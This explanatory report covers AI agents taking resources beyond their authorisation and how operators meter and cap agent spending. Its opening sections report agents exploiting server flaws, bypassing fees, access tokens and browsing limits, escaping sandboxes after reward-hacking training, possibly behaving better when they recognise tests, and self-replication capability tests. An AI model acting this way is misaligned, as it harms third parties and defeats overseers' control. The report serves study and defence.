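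The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is high, but it comes from a hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, not from ordinary work.

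Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation with two parts. One is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. That belief matters for judging motive, because an agent that breaks into a server it thinks is simulated has gained access it wasn't given, but may not have been willing to take anything from a real person. At the time, Anthropic hadn't established how much the models knew.

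The company then looked for less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, got around limits on its web-browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

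*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. This is the closest any of these cases comes to taking money. Claude didn't gain any, but it took data its operator would have had to buy, and the operator's bill would show nothing unusual. Rijo notes that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Most of the cases came to light in a review of old transcripts that began in July, so nobody had noticed them at the time.

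Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

### Does training to win cause it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blame reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of tools became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident, and that training reinforced these attempts. If cheating raises a model's score in training and often requires access to something off limits, the model may learn to seek access.

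Anthropic tested this idea by training a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. It then put the model into simulated situations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model faking the results of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including those of other companies. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

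This is better evidence than the incidents themselves, because the comparison with the earlier version of the same model isolates the effect of the training. It also suggests that the model didn't need a general desire for resources to attack other people's computers. It had learned to put great weight on getting high scores, and access was a way to get them. That is still instrumental acquisition by the definition in the previous section. But researchers deliberately trained this model on flawed tasks, which are less common in ordinary training, so the result can't show how much ordinary training contributed to the real incidents.

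### Measuring inclination

An incident shows that an agent took something once. To compare models, researchers need to put them in the same situation many times and count how often each one does it. Anthropic runs controlled tests of this kind to measure how readily its models escape from a sandbox.

Claude Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape in these tests, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). It also got better at finding software flaws, which should make escaping easier, so the lower tendency seems to reflect a change in inclination rather than a loss of ability.

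The models may behave better because they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites behavioural audits, separate from the sandbox tests, in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they recognised a test and let that affect a choice. Anthropic found these signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Some of the improvement in the sandbox tests may therefore come from the models recognising them as tests, and Mythos 5.2 might escape more often in real use.

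A model's inclination also depends on the software around it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and host software that ChatGPT's customers use. A rate measured in one setting may therefore be a poor estimate for another, such as when a model tested in a bare environment is put into a finished product, or when a developer removes the product's protections.

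### Measuring ability

Other tests measure what an agent can acquire when somebody tells it to. The best-known example is *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. It covers four things a model would need to do to copy itself and survive without human help: obtain resources, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), install them on new computers, and stay there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families.

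The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, for example, but struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require. Black and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

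The 50% needs explaining, because it is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. A model could pass this mark on a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten. That is a sensible standard for a dangerous ability, since an agent can often retry, but it makes the models sound more dependable than they were. Retrying is also less useful when a failed attempt attracts attention, as a rejected identity check might.

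*RepliBench* tested models that are now old, and the 2026 incidents have made some of its findings out of date. Agents gained control of dozens of servers at another company, which shows that they can obtain computing power in the real world, at least when they work together and nobody stops them. None of the companies reported that an agent had copied its own weights to the machines it took over.

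*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a fee of $2 a day. The model has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The benchmark is meant to test whether models can run a business over a long period without losing track, and whether they can acquire capital, which the paper notes many dangerous scenarios would require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and models rarely recovered from these mistakes.

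Neither test reveals whether an agent would do these things unasked. An agent told to earn a profit is following instructions when it does so, and a poor score doesn't show restraint. Results on what agents can do are most useful alongside results on what they do unasked. A model that can rent computers and almost never takes unauthorised ones needs less monitoring than one that often does, and a model that is inclined to take them but can't is safe only until a successor gains the ability.

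### Agents built to pay their own way

Some developers deliberately build agents that must earn money to keep running. Automaton, an open-source project from Conway Research, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and deducts the agent's computing costs from it. The agent has to find paid work, switches to a cheaper model when funds run low, and stops when the wallet is empty.

Such an agent acquires money and computing power all the time, but its owner has authorised it to. Money it earns honestly and spends on its own servers is covered by that authorisation, however large the sum. The agent would exceed its authorisation if it took over somebody else's machine or got the money by fraud.

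An agent like this also can't show whether AI systems come to want resources by themselves, because its developer has made earning money a condition of continuing to run. The design does give the agent more reason to steal computing power, since using a computer for free would help it when its funds were about to run out. If one of these agents mined cryptocurrency on its own server, it would be doing its job, but the traffic through a firewall would be much the same as when mining on ROME's training servers set off a security alarm.

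## How should an agent's use of compute and APIs be metered?

Metering means measuring resource use and attributing it to a particular agent, task or account. Software can't enforce a spending limit without it. An operator needs to meter several resources, because an agent can use far too much of one while its use of the others looks normal.

### One task in six units

Suppose an agent fixes some failing tests in ten model calls. As in the earlier worked example, it starts with a 2,000-token prompt, and each tool result adds 1,000 tokens. It also writes 5,000 tokens. The prices below are for Claude Opus 5.5 with caching. The time, processor and memory figures are typical ones from *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks and sampled the machine's processor and memory use every second.

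| Unit | Reading | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 model calls | How much text each call processes |
| Tokens | 65,000 in, 5,000 out | The work that tools do |
| Elapsed time | 5.8 minutes | How much of anything the agent used in that time |
| Processor time | 46 seconds of one core | Memory, and the model's work on the provider's machines |
| Memory | 185 MB at rest, up to 2 GB during tests | How long the agent needed it |
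| Money | $0.17 | Anything the operator doesn't pay for |

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but they reveal the least about how much compute an agent uses. If each tool result were ten times as long, the agent would still make ten calls, but they would process 470,000 input tokens instead of 65,000. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that requests per second no longer help customers estimate their bills, because a five-word prompt can set off expensive operations.

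Tokens track the model's work much better, but their price varies because caching makes re-read text cheaper. Token counts can also fail to reflect expensive actions, since ordering a huge server takes no more tokens than ordering a small one. The agent that ran up a $6,531 bill scanning a hobbyists' network had ordered five servers with 48 virtual processors each, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). Members of the online community thought a $5-a-month server could have handled the scan.

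Elapsed time is a poor guide to cost. The two agents that talked to each other for nine days used about 60,000 tokens, while the accounting agent reportedly spent $50,000 in under an hour. Time also varies between runs of the same task. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time.

Money is the natural unit for a budget because it puts every resource on one scale. But a bill shows what the operator owes, which can differ from what the agent used. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider in the network-scanning case, later reduced the bill to $1,894, although the servers had done the same work. A bill also leaves out anything the agent charges to somebody else's account.

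An operator can get a single reading from resources measured in different units by dividing each resource's use by its budget and taking the highest fraction, as Ye and Tan do. If the agent above had budgets of 100,000 input tokens, 50 calls and $5, it would have used 65%, 20% and 3% of them, so the reading would be 65%. This avoids having to decide how many tokens a second of processor time is worth.

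### Metering inside the machine

A model provider can report how many tokens an agent uses but can't measure what happens on the computer running the agent. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, waiting for the model took 40% to 45% of the time. Starting the agent and running its tools took the rest.

The average processor load was low, at about 13% of one core with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8% with GLM-4.7-Flash. Memory was harder to manage because the agent's own software used about 185 MB, but running tests could push the total far higher for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged only 264 MB. Judging by the average, a small machine would seem to be enough, and a meter that sampled every minute would probably miss the peak.

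Peak memory depended on the command the agent ran. The number of conversation rounds hardly predicted it (the correlation was below 0.11). A test of a medical-imaging library used about 4 GB, while a test of a video-streaming tool used 291 MB, though both appeared in the log as the same kind of tool call.

Linux can measure and limit the combined resource use of a group of processes, called a control group or cgroup. Operators usually put a whole agent in one cgroup. AgentCgroup, built by Zheng and colleagues, divides that group by tool call, so the operator can see which call needed the 4 GB.

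More detailed measurements still need interpreting. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, and one agent ran the same command 56 times in a row. Programmers also re-run tests after every change, so the count alone doesn't show which repetitions were wasteful.

### Before the call or after it

The simplest way to meter a model call is to wait for it to finish and read the provider's usage report. This gives the actual token counts, but only after the operator has spent the money. If a budget has 10 cents left and the next call costs 40 cents, this meter will allow the call and then report that the budget is 30 cents over.

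Metering before the call works like a hotel's hold on a credit card. The host estimates the most the call could cost and reserves that amount:

reservation = (estimated input tokens × input price) + (maximum output tokens × output price)

If the reservation exceeds the remaining budget, the host refuses the call. Otherwise it makes the call, then replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed the budget.

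The estimate therefore has to be high enough to be safe without tying up too much money. Khan, whose catalogue of overspending came with a budgeting tool, compared three ways of making it:

| Estimator | Reserved amount ÷ actual cost | Delay added to each call |
|---|---|---|
| Default, based on the request's length in bytes | Usually given as 4 to 6 | Negligible |
| Adaptive | 2.11 (median) | Negligible |
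| Exact token count | About 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The default needs a wide margin because byte counts predict token counts only roughly. For Anthropic's models, the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 when requests contained complicated tool descriptions, so Khan doubles the estimate.

The range of 4 to 6 leaves out a lot of variation. Over 5,190 calls, the default reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average but only 2.5 times at the median, so a minority of calls with reservations far above their cost must have raised the average. Judged by the median, the adaptive estimator is only a modest improvement. Khan also reports that 25.5% of the money the default reserved was needed, which implies a factor of 3.9 and makes the adaptive estimator look much better. The improvement an operator can expect probably depends on the workload.

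Exact counting adds about 9 to 17 seconds to a ten-call task, which is at most 5% of the 5.8 minutes in the example. Many operators would accept that delay. But only the input can be counted exactly before a call, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. If the host reserves enough for a 4,000-token answer and the model writes 200 tokens, most of the amount reserved for the answer goes unused.

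Reserving too much costs nothing extra if the provider bills for actual use, but it can stop work early. In one of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The host allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. At the same average cost, the remaining money would have covered about five more. On prepaid accounts, the reserved money must also be in the account. Khan calculates that a business running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would need to set aside $3,000 to spend $500.

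When several agents share a budget, the host can prevent the delegation overruns described earlier by checking the balance and reserving units in a single step. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, with each call using 23. When the host checked the balance before each call but recorded the usage only afterwards, the agents used 69 units. When it reserved 31 units for each call and let only one agent reserve at a time, it stayed within the budget but allowed only one call, although two would have fitted.

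Metering works best when it is done both before and after a call, because the estimate beforehand prevents overspending and the usage report afterward corrects the estimate. The operator needs the provider's current prices to make the estimate and has to trust the provider's usage report, which may be missing if somebody cancels a reply partway through. Khan recommends checking the running total against the provider's actual bill.

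### Hidden reasoning

Many models reason at length before they answer. The provider may hide this reasoning from the customer or show only a summary, but it bills for all the reasoning tokens. According to Khan, the usual output limit doesn't restrict these tokens, so a reservation based on that limit can be too low.

Suppose an operator limits a model's answer to 1,000 tokens, which would cost 2 cents at Opus 5.5's output price. If the limit covers only the visible answer and the model first produces 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the output costs 42 cents, 21 times the amount reserved.

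Whether this happens depends on what the provider counts toward its output limit. A limit that covers both reasoning and the answer caps the cost, but the model may use the whole allowance on reasoning and never reach an answer. Operators need to check what the limit covers for each model they use. Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own reasoning controls and warns that early estimates of how much to reserve for reasoning were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

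Ye and Tan count input, reasoning and output tokens separately, so the operator can at least see how much was spent on each. But when the reasoning is hidden, the operator can't check the provider's count of reasoning tokens against the text.

### How late the bill arrives

Cloud providers measure use continuously but can take hours to turn it into charges. InfoQ reports that AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old. It describes a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after someone stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. In that case and the network-scanning one, the customers learned of the problem from a credit-card charge, not from an AWS alert.

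The providers acknowledge this delay in their documentation. AWS says it updates its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that customers may pass their threshold before it notifies them. AWS charges also take time to appear after a customer uses a service, so the total delay can be longer than the gap between updates. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs are typically available within a day but sometimes take longer.

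At a steady rate of spending, the amount an operator can't yet see is the rate multiplied by the delay. For the three large bills described so far, that gives:

| Case | Approximate rate | Unseen after 12 hours | Unseen after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-scanning agent | $270 an hour | $3,300 | $23 |
| Stolen access keys | $580 an hour | $7,000 | $49 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 an hour | All $50,000 | $4,200 |

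The accounting agent had finished spending before a 12-hour update would have shown any of it.

Providers can reduce the delay by estimating spending. Google's new spending caps for AI services multiply use by the list price and ignore discounts, which lets them take effect within minutes, according to Nambi. The estimate may be higher than the eventual bill, but it is much more useful for stopping a runaway agent than an exact figure that arrives the next day. Google Cloud says requests already under way will still finish, and the customer pays for any overrun.

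Fresher data can also cost more to produce. *Cost management* (2025), from the cloud data company Snowflake, says customers can have their budgets updated hourly but will pay more for the computing this requires.

Operators can also meter actions instead of charges. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log records within minutes that somebody has started a server or called a model. The log doesn't give the cost, but anyone can look up the hourly price of a large server. An alert sent when five of them were ordered would have reached the operator almost a day before the bill did.

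### Ethereum's long experiment with metering

Ethereum has metered programs written by strangers since 2015. It is a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers, each of which must run the programs that users submit. A program that never stopped, or that took far more work than its author paid for, could slow the whole network.

Ethereum therefore gives every basic operation a price in a unit called gas. *Broken Metre*, by Perez and Livshits, gives the example of a program that multiplies two numbers and stores the result. Loading each of three numbers costs 3 gas, the multiplication costs 5 and storing the result costs 20,000. With a fixed charge of 21,000, the total is 41,014 gas. The user states in advance how much gas the program may use and what they will pay for each unit. If the gas runs out, Ethereum undoes the program's changes but keeps the payment.

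This works only if each operation's price matches the work it requires, and in 2016 some prices were far too low. Looking up the size of another program cost 20 gas, although it made every computer search its disk. That September, attackers flooded the network with these lookups. When Perez and Livshits later re-ran the attackers' transactions, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. Another attack used a free operation to create new accounts, which filled the computers' memory.

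In October 2016, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) announced EIP-150, a rule change meant to bring prices closer to the computation required. The price of one lookup operation rose from 20 gas to 700, and the price of an operation that had been free rose to 5,000.

Perez and Livshits then measured how well gas tracked the resources that programs used. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match. For storage, the correlation rose from 0.78 before EIP-150 to 0.91 afterwards, but for processor time it slipped from 0.53 to 0.51. Division used the same amount of gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. The abstract's claim of "very little correlation" between gas and resources such as processor time and memory is too strong, since the correlation for memory was 0.76 after the change. But even a strong overall correlation offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose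 the most underpriced operations.

To show this, Perez and Livshits used an automated search to find programs that ran for as long as possible per unit of gas. These programs were on average more than 100 times slower than typical ones. The worst used about 9.9 million gas and took 93 seconds, although Ethereum's original prices were meant to limit that much gas to about 10 seconds. They reported the problem privately and received a $5,000 reward.

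The right prices also changed over time. As Ethereum's records grew, looking something up took more work, so *EIP-1884* raised the price of reading stored data from 200 gas to 800. The increase, which took effect in December 2019, wasn't enough. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes how the developers considered adding a penalty for lookups that found nothing. They dropped the idea because the computer would have to do the lookup before it knew whether to charge the penalty, and by then the program might not have enough gas left to pay. In April 2021 they instead raised the price for data that a program hadn't already read, which increased overall costs by less than 1%. Together with a faster way of storing the records, this made the attack about 50 times less effective.

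A single price list can't suit every mix of work. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) compared Ethereum with Base, a faster network that uses the same gas prices. Storage writes accounted for 35% of the gas used to run programs on Ethereum, while programs on Base used more for reading data and for computation. Heimbach and Babel favour pricing such resources separately. They also found that gas estimates made before a program ran were unstable. Using slightly different recent records changed the estimate for 14% of transactions on Ethereum and 46% on Base.

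### What transfers to agents

Ethereum's experience is a strong argument against charging the same amount for every tool call. If a web search, a file read and a new server each count as one call, an attacker or a badly stuck agent can do the most damage with whichever call uses the most resources. Ethereum's experience also supports using separate meters, revising prices regularly and making reservations before work starts. If the cost of even a short program with fixed prices is hard to estimate, an operator shouldn't expect a precise estimate for a whole agent session.

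Metering agents differs from metering programs on Ethereum in two ways. Every computer on Ethereum runs the same operations and can check the gas count, but an operator can't re-run a provider's model to check its token count. Also, the person who submits a program on Ethereum pays for it, so raising a price discourages attackers. In most attacks on agents, the victim pays. Better metering lets the victim see what an attack costs, but raising the price of a tool call doesn't cost the attacker anything.

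### Whose charge is it?

A usage total doesn't help much if nobody knows which agent ran it up. A useful record would link each charge to the user who gave the task, the agent that took it on, any sub-agent it used, and the tool involved.

Providers often identify customers by API key, a secret code that a program sends with each request. Google Cloud, for example, can break spending down by key, which works well if each agent has its own. If three agents share a key and the bill is $30, the operator can't tell whether each spent $10 or one got stuck and spent $28. The provider never received information about which agent sent each request, so the operator can't work it out from the bill later. A stolen key causes the same problem, because the thief's charges look like the owner's.

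Separate keys help, but they don't identify the user or the tool. An operator can get more detail by sending every request through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. Cloudflare sells one that calculates the cost of each request as it happens and lets customers sort spending by any label they attach. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports that AWS launched its own, Bedrock Gateway, on 1 December 2026. According to PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026), Bedrock Gateway gives each user and group a dollar budget and checks that budget before a request reaches the model.

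Sub-agents need their own labels too. A sub-agent can make many model calls, but the agent that starts it may record only a single tool call. Ye and Tan require the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents to fit within its own budget, so all resource use has a place in the hierarchy.

Charges that a tool causes later are harder to assign. Because the host resends old results, a result of T tokens that arrives after call k in a session of N calls goes through the model N − k times, and adds

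T × (N − k)

input tokens to the session. A tool that returns 20,000 tokens after the first of ten calls therefore adds 180,000. On the bill, those tokens appear as ordinary model input spread over nine calls. An operator who charged the tool only for its own fee would think it was cheap, which is how the padded replies that Zhang and colleagues studied could go unnoticed. Charging the tool for the re-reading, at the cached price, would make the cause visible.

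Attributing use to individual agents also helps an operator notice when one agent takes resources from another. When OpenAI's agents pooled their computing power, a meter on the whole account could have shown nothing unusual, but a record of which agent was working on which task would have shown some agents working on other agents' tasks.

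## How should an agent's use be bounded?

Metering shows an operator how much an agent has used, but stopping the agent requires a limit. A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can use a resource, and a quota restricts the total it can use.

### Rate limits and quotas

Programmers usually limit a rate with a token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits, not units of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r new ones per second until it is full. Each call uses up one permit, and if the bucket is empty, the call has to wait or fail. In t seconds, an agent can use the permits that were already there (at most b) and the ones that arrive (at most r·t), so the number of calls is at most

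b + r·t

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a method that refills a customer's allowance continuously. A limit that resets at fixed times instead allows bursts above the intended rate. If an agent may make 60 calls a minute and the count resets on the minute, it can make 60 calls in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

The capacity b lets an agent work in bursts, which agents often need to do. Zhang and Cao's figures suggest that a full bucket of 100 permits would let about 99% of instructions run without waiting.

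With b = 100 and one new permit a second, an agent can make 3,700 calls in an hour. At the accounting agent's average of about $3.33 a call, those would cost about $12,300. That is much less than $50,000, but still more than most operators would accept as a limit. Over a full day, the bucket would allow 86,500 calls, or about $288,000. To keep the daily bill under $500, the operator could add only two permits an hour, which is far too slow for an agent whose calls normally cost a cent.

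A rate limit should therefore be combined with a quota. A $50 quota would have stopped the accounting agent after 15 calls at that average price, however fast it made them. The rate limit is still useful because it stops one agent from crowding out others that share a service and gives people more time to notice a problem.

The quota should limit money as well as steps. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none had a built-in cost budget of the kind they propose. Khan gave several frameworks the same job and a spending cap of about half a cent. Those that counted only steps spent up to roughly 14 times the cap. Tools that checked spending after each call did better, but still allowed one call too many.

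### When refusals cause more requests

A limit refuses calls, and software often retries them. Retries at different levels multiply. Suppose a search tool makes three attempts before reporting a failure, the host runs a failed tool three times, and the model calls the tool five times. The search service then receives 45 requests for one search.

Retries can lead to what Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues call a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its cause has gone (*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, 2021). Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80, and its clients try a failing request up to three times. A brief fault makes every request fail, so the load rises to 240 a second. The service can't answer that many before the clients give up and retry, so the load stays at 240 even after someone fixes the fault. To recover, the service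 needs new requests to fall to about 33 a second, because three attempts at each would then just fit within its capacity.

Bronson and colleagues regard this feedback loop, rather than the fault that started it, as the root cause of such a failure, because a different fault could have started the same loop.

Agents seem likely to cause this kind of trouble. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overspending, and a company's agents often share one account, so they can all reach its limit at once. An agent's retries also cost more than those of ordinary software if the model has to read each error and decide what to do, because the host resends the history every time.

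One standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client waits 1 second after the first failure, then 2, then 4, doubling the wait each time. Ten retries then take about 17 minutes. Clients usually add a random amount to each wait so that they don't all retry at the same time. Backoff slows the requests but doesn't end them, so operators often combine it with a circuit breaker, software that counts recent failures and, after too many, blocks all requests for a while. It then lets one request through as a test and resumes normal service only if that request succeeds.

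A circuit breaker on a single tool may not stop an agent, because the model can switch to another tool and continue. One of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested spreads its loop over several tools. A host that counts calls and failures across the whole task would still detect the loop.

Whether a retry makes sense also depends on the reason for the refusal. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* advises customers who exceed a rate limit to slow down and try again. When a customer has reached a spending limit, a retry can't succeed until somebody raises the limit or the month ends. Both refusals carry the same error number, 429, so a host that reads only the number could go on retrying for weeks. According to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, Anthropic's rate-limit refusals include the number of seconds to wait.

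### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues designed four limits for the host to check before it sends anything back to the model. They tried strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones were:

- **Prompt size:** at most 20,000 input tokens in one call and 50,000 in a session.
- **Growth:** the prompt may not grow by more than 10,000 tokens between one call and the next. It also may not grow by more than three times the length of the first prompt, unless the growth is 2,000 tokens or less.
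- **Recursion:** at most 5 rounds of tool use in a row, 3 tool calls in a round and 15 tool calls in total.
- **Spend:** at most 10 cents.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks that had kept an agent going for more than one round. The four limits together stopped all of them under all three settings. The growth limit stopped most of them, usually at the second or third call. When the researchers turned it off, five of the six attacks they checked cost between 4 and 15 times as much before another limit stopped them, though none cost more than about 15 cents.

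Replaying a recording doesn't show how an attacker who knows the limits would adapt. Zhang and colleagues therefore built seven more sequences, most of which stayed just under the growth limit. The other limits stopped those, and the most expensive of the seven cost 10.5 cents. The limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and a provider's own restriction on message size stopped the other two.

False alarms were rare in short conversations. The growth limit misfired in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%), both of which began with a very short prompt that made ordinary growth look large by comparison. But the harmless runs averaged only about three turns. When the researchers gave agents 60 longer jobs of 8 to 12 steps, the moderate recursion limit interrupted all 60 at the sixth turn. They then changed that limit to account for how fast the history was growing. The new version interrupted none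 of the 60 jobs, and the four limits still stopped all 41 attacks, but the spending limit now ended 7 of the jobs early.

These settings would be far too strict for a real coding agent. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected from working developers, the median call re-read about 119,000 tokens and the median session cost 61 cents. Even the relaxed settings, which allow 100,000 tokens per call and 50 cents per session, would have stopped more than half of those sessions. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to choose their own values instead of copying the experiment's. Looser values would cause fewer false alarms but let an attack run longer, and nobody has measured this tradeoff in long coding sessions.

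The researchers also searched 3,830 public code repositories of MCP tools. Only 71 had code resembling any of the four limits, and none had all four. This is weak evidence that agents lack protection, because the limits belong in the host and these repositories mostly contain the tools that a host connects to.

### Paying for progress

A fixed cap stops an agent that has nearly finished at the same point as one that is stuck. Zhang and colleagues instead tried raising the spending limit in stages. The agent began with 10 cents, and its limit rose to 13 cents when it had reached 7 of 10 milestones and to 16 cents when it had reached all 10. The host checked each milestone itself and ignored what the model or its tools reported, so that an agent could not unlock more money just by claiming to be nearly done.

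An agent using the model Mistral Small 4 completed 22 of 24 tasks with staged budgets, compared with 13 under a fixed cap of 10 cents. The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks before they were finished, and the staged budgets interrupted none.

However, the staged budget was also larger. The study didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, under which the agent might have completed just as many tasks. The advantage of staging is that it would stop a stuck agent at 10 cents, while a fixed 16-cent cap would let it spend all 16. The tasks also cost almost exactly 10 cents, so tiny differences in price determined whether the agent finished. Under the fixed cap that the study did test, the agent completed 9 of 12 tasks when the fixed-cap version ran second and could probably reuse cached text, but only 4 of 12 when it ran first.

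An operator can also make a budget last longer by shortening the history. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the host replaced old tool results with brief summaries of the facts in them, using fixed rules rather than a model to write the summaries. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 with one provider and 11 with another. When the host deleted the old results instead, they completed only 2 with each. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full history rather than summarising it raised the cost by 21% with one provider and 30% with the other.

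The summaries worked well partly because each step of these tasks produced one clearly marked record that the agent would need. A coding agent often can't know which line of a file will matter until twenty steps later, so a summary could leave out a line it needs. The maintainers of smolagents worried about this.

### One-time budgets

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on progress with budgets that an agent can't renew. The host divides a task into fixed subtasks before work begins. Each subtask gets one token budget, based on how many tokens ordinary runs of similar tasks used. The agent can decide how to carry out a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or get a new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its name. The host counts a subtask as finished only after checking the business's own records, for example to see whether an order's status has changed.

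If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can pay for another attempt from a recovery pool. The whole task shares one pool, which never refills, and the number of attempts is limited. If the pool refilled, an attacker could get more money released by making the agent fail repeatedly.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on simulated customer-service tasks, with and without attacks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the budgets or checks. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack:

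| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with it | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Padding in several tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The defence added almost no overhead when there was no attack. It saved the most when a tool returned one enormous result, but much of that saving may come simply from its limit on the size of tool results. It worked less well against heavy padding, where it reduced the share of tasks completed from 57% to 43%. That would have helped an attacker who wanted to disrupt the work and didn't care about the bill.

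Across all intensities, the agent completed between 55% and 64% of attacked tasks with the recovery pool and between 21% and 31% without it, depending on the attack. It used less than 40% of the pool on average. So a cap that ends the task at the first sign of trouble can cause more tasks to fail than one that allows a second attempt.

The method requires a list of subtasks written in advance and a trustworthy record of when each is finished. It suits tasks like changing an airline booking, but works much less well for open-ended research, where often nobody knows the steps beforehand and there may be no database that records whether an idea was good.

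### Sharing a budget among agents

Limits on individual agents can fail to limit total spending when agents start other agents. Suppose every agent has a $5 cap and may start three sub-agents, each with its own $5 cap. After three levels of sub-agents, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, which can spend $200 in total without any of them exceeding its cap.

Ye and Tan prevent this with what they call a conservation law. If a parent agent has a budget B and gives its children b₁, b₂ and so on, then

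b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

The same rule applies when child agents create their own children, so the total stays at $5 however many agents there are. Ye and Tan suggest that the parent keep 10% to 15% in reserve for coordination and unexpected costs. When a child finishes, any unspent money goes back into a shared pool for the others.

They tested the conservation law on 50 research topics, each handled by a researcher, an analyst and a report writer who shared 100,000 tokens. They found no violations, which is unsurprising because their software checks the sum of the budgets before handing any out. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software counts tokens only after each call, so an agent can exceed its budget even when the conservation law holds. To limit actual use, the host also has to reserve money before each call.

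In a second experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. With no token limit and up to six rounds, they used 34,606, so the contract reduced token use by 90%. The contract also made token use far more predictable. Without it, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the average, which suggests that a few very large runs made up much of the total.

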